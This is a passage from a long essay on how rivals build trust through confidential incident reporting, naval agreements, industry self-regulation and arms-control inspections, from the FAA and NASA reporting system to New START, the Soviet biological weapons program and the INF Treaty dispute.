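The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975, a few months after the TWA crash, but it attracted little support. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions. Pilots and others who had contributed to it believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA also enforced the rules of the air, so pilots who reported their mistakes were reporting them to the agency that could punish them.

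From April 15, 1976, the FAA paid NASA to run the program now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA already studied human error in flying, and it could not punish anyone. Pilots' and controllers' organizations agreed to recommend the system after the FAA promised to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database. This protected companies as well as individuals, because no airline could use the reports to embarrass a competitor.

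Each NASA reporting form had a detachable strip with the reporter's name. An analyst could use the strip to phone the reporter for more details. The analyst then sent it back as a receipt and deleted anything else in the report that might identify anyone. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours and destroyed the original report after 45 days. It passed on a name only if the report described a crime or an accident.

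If somebody reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved. The waiver did not cover crimes or accidents. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still act on evidence from elsewhere. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, and NASA received more than 5,000. In 1979 NASA's alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet, and others got outdated charts corrected.

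That March the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the immunity but keep reporters' names secret. In 1976 and 1977, he said, the immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that his regional directors had learned nothing important from the reports.

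Opponents replied that abuse was rare. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries to NASA about particular incidents, only 175 matched a report. Congressman John Burton found that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time. The FAA eventually settled for a narrower immunity that covered only the person who filed the report. He had to prove that he had filed it within ten days, and he could not have an earlier violation on record. The FAA could still find that he had broken a rule, but it could not fine him or suspend his license.

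The number of reports kept growing, so the broader immunity was probably not essential. The annual total rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on the program's alerts. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million in total and has issued more than 8,150 alerts based on them. These figures show that people are willing to report, but are a poor measure of safety. Air traffic has also grown since 1976, and some pilots report mainly to protect themselves. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

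### How two navies dealt with near-collisions

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's paths. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days. Both navies risked losing ships, and a misread maneuver might have started a war.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. It banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The navies also agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and hold an annual review meeting, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

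*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral Weinel told the American delegates not to boast, not to show any interest in secrets, and to be completely honest. The Soviet admiral, Alekseyev, had lost his luggage on the way, and when they met, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The two sides later agreed on a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

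Neither navy revealed much at these meetings, because each had already seen the other's ships come too close, but the officers could exchange explanations. In this repeated game, each navy could see almost immediately when the other's captains broke the rules, and both had reason to care about future encounters because their fleets would soon meet again.

Winkler reports that the number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Relations between the governments also improved in the early 1970s, which may account for part of the fall. The events of September 1983 are better evidence that the agreement worked. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, even though relations between the governments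 were very bad. An American admiral recalled that the Soviet delegates at the 1984 review discussed the matter openly and did everything they could to restore confidence.

Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the US delegation, thought the Soviet Navy had its own political reasons to preserve the agreement, even when the two governments were barely speaking. In his view, dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

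Submarines offer a rough comparison. The agreement had no rules for encounters between them, and American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and again in 1993. But submarines try to stay hidden from each other, so rules might not have prevented the collisions.

Later Russian behavior shows that the Incidents at Sea agreement does not restrain a government that wants a confrontation. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes near the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic (U.S. Naval Institute, *Revisit Incidents at Sea*). The two navies still held their annual review that June, and the Americans used it to complain about such flights (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief*, 2016). The navies skipped the 2020 review because of the pandemic and met in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

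### A chemical industry program without penalties

An accident at one chemical company can also hurt the others. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices for controlling pollution, preventing accidents and preparing for emergencies. Every member had to adopt it.

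As King and Lenox describe the early program, companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether companies in the program cut their pollution faster than companies outside it. They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Then they measured how each company's record changed from year to year.

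Companies in Responsible Care polluted more than comparable nonmembers when the program began, and in the main estimates they also improved more slowly afterward. Estimates from a stricter method, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant effect in either direction. But that method can use only companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these (membership grew from 130 to 160). The safest conclusion is that the program did not speed up its members' progress. They had plenty of room to improve, since toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the ten years.

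King and Lenox suspect that some polluters joined to escape pressure to change, since outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself. Every company therefore has an interest in the others' good behavior, but is also tempted to leave the effort to them.

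King and Lenox had no data on accidents or emergency planning, where members may have done better. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The association later made the program stricter. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one of its officials told the student newspaper that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added security rules that outside auditors had to verify. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox helped the program fulfill its promise, and he cites a federal report in support. King is not a neutral judge of his own research's effect, and the emissions data end in 1996, too early to show whether the changes worked.

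### What the successful arrangements share

| | Who receives the information | What protects the party that reports | What a party risks if it does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | An institute that the utilities own jointly | Confidential reports and grades | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher insurance rates, action by the NRC |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Removal of names, limited immunity | A penalty that a report could have prevented |
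| Incidents at Sea Agreement | The other navy | Private talks between officers | Protests, and similar treatment of its own ships |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association | Companies assess themselves | Mild pressure from other members |

In the three arrangements that worked, the party that reports has some protection, and the party that stays silent or behaves badly has something to lose. Responsible Care offered its members a better reputation, but they risked very little in return. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. Judging by the aviation system, these outsiders should not be the people who collect the reports. Pilots told NASA what they would not tell the FAA, but the FAA's power to punish them still gave them a reason to file promptly.

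To trust a promise of protection, people also need to see that earlier promises were kept. The FAA's handling of the near-collision study made pilots doubt its later promises, while NASA earned their confidence with each report it handled. Even Bond accepted in 1979 that NASA had kept its sources secret, and he used this as part of his case for ending the immunity. By then pilots had some relational trust in NASA but still very little in the FAA.

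The information competitors share also has little commercial use. INPO's members tell each other about equipment failures but not about their costs or power sales, and they must not use what they learn for commercial advantage. SEMATECH's members likewise kept their best production methods private.

Sharing is easier when the parties are few and do not compete much. King and Lenox note that there were fewer nuclear utilities than chemical companies, and that government regulation limited competition between the utilities. US utilities have since begun to compete for some of their business, but INPO's members have kept sharing. Weak competition may therefore have mattered more for starting the exchange than for keeping it going.

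## Can inspection take the place of trust?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspectors because each navy could watch the other's ships. Nobody can tell from outside how many warheads a missile carries, so from 2011 to 2020 American and Russian officers visited each other's nuclear bases and counted. Visits like these reduce how much trust rivals need, but each side still has to let the other's officers in and believe they have come only to count.

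### What inspection changes

Inspection limits the harm from misplaced trust. A country that learns early about a rival's secret program can respond before it falls far behind, so it needs less confidence in its rival before it cooperates. Inspection also exposes cheating sooner, which reduces the gain from cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Inspectors usually check a sample, so a cheat cannot know when they will find something. Let q be the chance that they catch a cheating country in any one year, after which cooperation ends for good. Another year of cheating gains the country T−R. With probability q it also costs the country R−P in every later year, a loss worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. Honesty pays if

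q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P)).

If a country gets a payoff of 5 each year it cheats undetected (T), 3 each year both sides comply (R) and 1 each year after it is caught (P), the inspections needed to keep it honest depend on how much it values the future. A country that values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's (δ = 0.9) will stay honest if cheating carries an 11 percent chance of getting caught each year. If it values next year's payoff at 60 percent of this year's (δ = 0.6), the chance has to be 67 percent.

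Letting inspectors in can also put the host at risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal where and how to attack. Two countries that both prefer restraint may then fail to agree on it. The host has to trust its inspectors not to misuse what they see, or find a way to show them less.

### How New START worked

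The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, a bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20. Both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found nothing on the aircraft to count.

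Twice a year each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved one into or out of service. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

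Inspectors checked these declarations on up to 18 short-notice visits a year. Up to ten could be to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight to places that held only weapons out of service. The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 visits, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one visit under New START could cover what had taken two under START I.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* describes the procedure. After landing in the country, the inspectors named the base they wanted to see. Within an hour, the host had to stop moving missiles out of that base and stop adding or removing warheads. At the base, the host declared how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a single warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The inspectors then chose one missile.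 The host's crew uncovered the missile's front section out of the inspectors' sight, but the inspectors could first search the room for spare reentry vehicles and then watch or seal the exits. The host could put a cover over each reentry vehicle, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared. If inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random, their chance of finding at least one violation each year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance would fall to 10 percent, and the cheating would last about ten years on average before inspectors found it. Small-scale cheating is therefore hard to catch, but it gains the cheat very little.

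The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, who ran arms control at the department, said the United States would announce an inspection about a day after Russia announced one. The visits continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although the lab-to-lab program almost entirely ended that year. Both countries still wanted to know how many warheads the other had deployed.

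### How the inspections ended

By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). But no inspector had visited a base since March 2020, when both governments agreed to stop because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States gave notice of a new inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites, saying that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The Americans denied this and argued that the treaty allowed exemptions only for particular problems at particular sites.

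On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. He also claimed that Western specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and called it absurd to let Americans inspect such places. Whether or not he meant this seriously, Coe and Vaynman describe the same danger, that inspections could help an enemy attack.

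Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data. In response, the United States withheld its own data, and from June 2023 it also withheld most of its notifications. The U.S. Department of State (2023) explained that the United States still announced missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits in 2024, but found that it may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for part of the year. American officials relied on satellites and other remote methods, with which they could rule out a large buildup but could not count the warheads on a particular missile. The department conceded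 that inspections would not have removed all doubt.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Trump wanted China to join a new agreement, but China refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

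Nothing has replaced the inspections. In late September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On November 19 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

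The inspections gave each side reliable information about the other's warheads for nine years. They ended because the two governments had become enemies over Ukraine, not because inspectors had exposed cheating. *The Aftermath*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, calls a return of inspectors implausible for now and suggests that countries could instead cooperate in letting satellites monitor their weapons. Countries would then not have to admit foreign inspectors, but satellites can count launchers and bombers much more easily than warheads inside a missile.

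### Checking a warhead without seeing it

New START inspectors counted reentry vehicles but did not check that each contained a real warhead. They had little need to, because a country that deployed a dummy would have wasted part of its allowance. If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, however, a country could cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real weapons. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart without learning how the real ones were built.

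Part of the answer is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still satisfy them that it is keeping its promise. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a surprise inspection of another member's site. The host may cover equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors into only some of the rooms, which they pick at random. It may also insist that they test samples only for whether chemicals listed in the treaty are present. These rules have been little tested in practice, because no member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

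Instruments can also hide most of what they measure. If a New START host said that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could ask for a neutron count, since plutonium constantly gives off neutrons. The host's officers first measured the background count B, at least 50 meters from the missile. The object passed if its own count was no higher than

B + 4√B.

With a background (B) of 100, the object passed at 140 or below. The added 4√B allowed for random variation, which would otherwise have made many harmless objects fail. The test could rule out a plutonium warhead but could not confirm one.

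Proving that an object is a warhead is harder, because the most informative measurements are also the most secret. Its gamma rays can reveal what it is made of and how much material it contains. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an instrument with an information barrier, which takes the secret measurement inside a closed box and shows the inspector only a red or green light. Scientists at Sarov built one and demonstrated it in 2009. It checked for plutonium, for the mixture of isotopes used in weapons, and for a mass above two kilograms, so a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium heavier than that would also have passed.

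*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) describes a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through an object at a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. Before the test, the host secretly loads that detector with 2,000 counts, so a real warhead brings the total to 5,000, give or take about 70. The host loads every other detector so that it also ends at 5,000. The inspectors see about the same number everywhere and learn nothing about the design. A dummy that let 3,500 neutrons through to the first detector would bring its total to 5,500, far outside the normal variation.

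The host could try to preload the detectors so that a dummy passes. To prevent this, the host prepares several identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a genuine warhead. They can take the genuine warhead from a missile on duty, where a country would be unlikely to keep a fake. Physicists have tested the idea on simple metal objects, but no treaty uses it.

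Both sides also have to be satisfied that nobody has tampered with any such instrument. The host fears that it hides a transmitter, and the inspectors fear that it shows a green light whatever it measures. If the host supplies ten copies, the inspectors can pick one to use and take the other nine apart. Provided that taking a copy apart reveals any tampering, a host that rigged one copy would have a one in ten chance of escaping detection, and a host that rigged more would certainly be caught. As with the yield measurements of 1988, engineers from both sides would have to work together for years before either side relied on the result.

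### When inspectors spy

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. Iraq had just lost the war and had little choice about admitting the inspectors. But its officials hid documents, and until 1995 they denied having made biological weapons.

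UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed U-2 spy planes from the United States and specialists from several countries. In the mid-1990s, inspectors also began listening in on Iraqi security forces to learn how they were hiding evidence.

In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that US intelligence agents had worked in Iraq disguised as UNSCOM technicians. They had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras, and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Gellman's sources said that UNSCOM did not know. Such messages had little to do with banned weapons but would have been useful to anyone planning to bomb Iraq or overthrow its government.

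By then the inspectors had already left. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. The spying explains at most part of Iraq's resistance, which had begun in 1991. Iraq had little to gain from full cooperation after 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright suggested that economic sanctions would probably stay as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power. But the reports confirmed what Iraq had said about the inspectors for years, and they made it harder for any later inspection body to appear neutral. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Iraq admitted them in November 2002, under threat of invasion.

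The inspections had achieved more than most people believed at the time. In 2004 an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably not made any since. The inspectors who returned in 2002 had found no stockpiles, but the US government did not take this as proof because, after years of Iraqi lies, it expected the evidence to be hidden, and it invaded in March 2003.

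### Does control drive out goodwill?

Even honest inspectors may weaken trust if the people they check feel insulted, or if good behavior looks like obedience. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested the second possibility in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). In two laboratory experiments, people dealt with a partner under a binding contract, a nonbinding contract or none. Those with binding contracts tended to credit the contract for their partner's cooperation, while those with nonbinding contracts gave the partner more of the credit. Once binding contracts were no longer available, the people who had used them had less trust in their partners.

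By the same reasoning, years of accurate Russian declarations may have given American officials better evidence that the inspections worked than that Russia could be trusted. Russia's conduct after 2023 was in some ways better evidence of its intentions, since it apparently stayed close to the limits without inspectors, though the United States was still monitoring it by satellite.

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied whether people give less when someone controls them. They gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let him choose how many to give up. The other player, the principal, received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or require a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a selfish principal should always set the minimum. About 70 agents took part at each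 of three levels of the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when left free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A low minimum therefore lost the principal a lot of goodwill and guaranteed very little. Only the highest minimum left the principal better off. Most agents who reacted badly said that they took control as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum as a rule of the game, which suggests that they resented the principal's decision more than the minimum itself.

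Later results were weaker. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two lower levels four times with 476 participants. Some people again gave less under control, but usually not enough to make control a significantly worse choice for the principal. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the findings from different countries as mixed, and suggest that the institutions people live under may affect how they react to control.

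These experiments may not apply to states or large companies. The agents were students who chose anonymously how much to give, for small sums, and anything they gave was a gift. Rivals seldom give each other gifts, so there is less goodwill for control to reduce. In the experiments, only the principal could control the agent, while New START let each side inspect the other under rules that both had negotiated. Officers who receive foreign inspectors at a missile base are following orders, so they are less free than a student to respond to an insult by doing less.

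The experiments may be more informative about cooperation that no agreement can require, such as volunteering information or fixing a problem before anyone asks. The United States lost cooperation it already had because the Department of Energy demanded to inspect Russian warhead assembly plants in person, though Russian secrecy rules were probably a bigger obstacle than hurt feelings.

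## What happens when one side is caught cheating?

New START's inspectors could count warheads because both governments agreed to admit them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for about 17 years. Other breakdowns of trust were less clear-cut. The United States and Russia could not agree on whether a new Russian missile broke a treaty, and in 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement that Iran was keeping. In business, Google's self-driving car company sued Uber over files an engineer took when he left.

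### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain, which no longer had such weapons, proposed a worldwide ban. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The resulting convention took effect in March 1975.

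At the end of 1971 Soviet leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their own program. They soon created an organization called Biopreparat to hide the work behind civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites and the Ministry of Defense another 15,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of Biopreparat's activity. Standby factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

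Few of the staff officially knew the purpose of their work. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that it was developing offensive weapons, according to slides from the University of Maryland's CISSM (2013). The others heard that the work was civilian or defensive, though one senior scientist said only an infant could have failed to understand its real purpose.

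Fear of an American program may explain part of the violation. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to falsely tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its program. They stopped in mid-1971, soon after the White House found out. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought such false beliefs might have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and did not think the deception had affected the decision to violate the convention. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) gives more weight to biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the military had the money. If that is right, American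 reassurance would not have stopped the program. The deception was still reckless, because in a stag hunt a false report of cheating can make an honest party cheat.

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat and were still telling this story abroad in 1988. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were harming the convention. According to *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992), the US government reported every year from 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. But Davis recalls that a senior British official called the threat "nebulous" even after the Sverdlovsk leak.

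In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that only Pasechnik's information was credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention. According to the National Security Archive, the American and British ambassadors quietly protested in Moscow on May 14, 1990. When a Biopreparat official brought a draft reply to the foreign ministry, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

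American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo records prove that he knew about it. In the same years he was earning Western trust on other weapons by withdrawing tanks and destroying missiles. Both governments kept their complaint private, partly because he was struggling to hold the Soviet Union together and they did not want to weaken him further.

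The detection lag was 15 years, counting from 1975 to the protest of 1990. In the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a δ of 0.95 and periods of a year, cheating benefits the cheater once the lag reaches 14 years. Suspicion arose much sooner, but the United States could not impose much of a penalty based on suspicion alone. It is less certain whether the Soviet Union gained anything. Davis writes that it had long-range missiles ready to carry plague, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them and thinks the weapons could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Zilinskas points out that a secret weapon also cannot deter anyone.

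### The visits to Biopreparat

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to Biopreparat, and in January 1991 they visited four institutes. Negotiating the terms took so long that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, officials said the milling machines were for grinding salt. Soviet experts toured four American sites that December and claimed that the derelict production lines they saw were being held in reserve.

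In January 1992, under American pressure, President Yeltsin acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996), he banned the program by decree in April but put a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces in charge of ending it. He also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the program but never did.

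After another defector reported that work was continuing, Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research budget by 30 percent, though Yeltsin had promised in February to cut it to zero. Russia also agreed to negotiate reciprocal visits to military laboratories with "unrestricted access".

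Western experts visited four sites in late 1993 and early 1994, all nominally civilian. At three they found evidence of weapons work since 1975, such as chambers for testing germ aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. They never got into the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and rules for the visits first, and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the US government did not answer.

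The Russians had also used their right to make return visits, asking to see two American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over these visits contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a proposed system for verifying the convention, which would have made later violations easier to catch.

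The United States and the European Union learned more by funding the conversion of Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work, which gave them enough access to satisfy themselves that the work there had become legitimate. The 1992 agreement had also provided for help with conversion and for scientific exchanges, but Kelly writes that the parties never got to them because they were arguing about access to military sites. As in the lab-to-lab program, Russian institutes were more willing to admit foreigners who funded them than those who accused them. The military laboratories did not need foreign money, and they were still closed to foreigners in 2016. By then, Zilinskas reports, Russian officials had withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and were again claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

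### A missile with a disputed range

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after both sides finished destroying their banned missiles. Some years later, Russia developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

The treaty allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, so the dispute was over how far this missile had flown and from what kind of launcher. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing a missile meant for ships. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they gave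 Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

American officials raised the matter with Russia by 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking its promise "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" such a missile. It repeated the accusation in each of the next four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). In March 2017 a senior American official confirmed that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records. Yet the US government did not publicly name the missile until late that year.

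Publishing evidence of a violation can expose the spies or satellites that found it. The U.S. State Department's *2020 Compliance Report* explains that many cases involve highly classified information and countries skilled at deception. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticizes the same report for offering little evidence. Withholding evidence protects a government's sources, but it also makes it easier for the accused to deny the violation. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the Americans had never presented any evidence, a claim that Voice of America judged false.

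Russia responded by accusing the United States of having missile-defense launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019, talks in Geneva failed, and Russian officers showed foreign military attachés the canister of the 9M729 and said the missile's range was 480 kilometers. American officials stayed away because looking at a canister would not have told them how far the missile could fly. An earlier violation, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, had been easier to settle because satellites could photograph it.

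President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, and the treaty ended six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's updated 2019 report. All NATO members agreed that Russia had violated the treaty (NATO, 2019). Their agreement is stronger evidence than an American statement alone, though the allies relied partly on American intelligence. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a launcher of the type Russia had complained about to fire a cruise missile more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon said that the launchers in Romania had a different configuration. The test showed that Russia's complaint had some technical basis, though it did not excuse the Russian missile.

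New START inspections continued throughout this dispute. The Washington Times (2020) reported that in June 2020 the US arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, accused Russia of nine major failures to comply with arms control agreements but acknowledged that it was keeping to New START. The two governments extended the treaty in February 2021.

### Leaving the Iran nuclear agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits kept Iran about a year away from being able to build a nuclear weapon. On May 8, 2018, President Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began restoring sanctions. According to UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018), he did not claim that Iran was violating the terms. He objected to the terms, especially because the limits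 on enriching uranium would lapse after 10 to 15 years.

The next day Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), confirmed in his *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (2018) that Iran was keeping its commitments. Later that month the IAEA reported that Iran had 123.9 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, well below its limit of 300, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA*. However, the inspectors complained that Iran had been slow to allow some visits, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran staying within nuclear deal's restrictions*.

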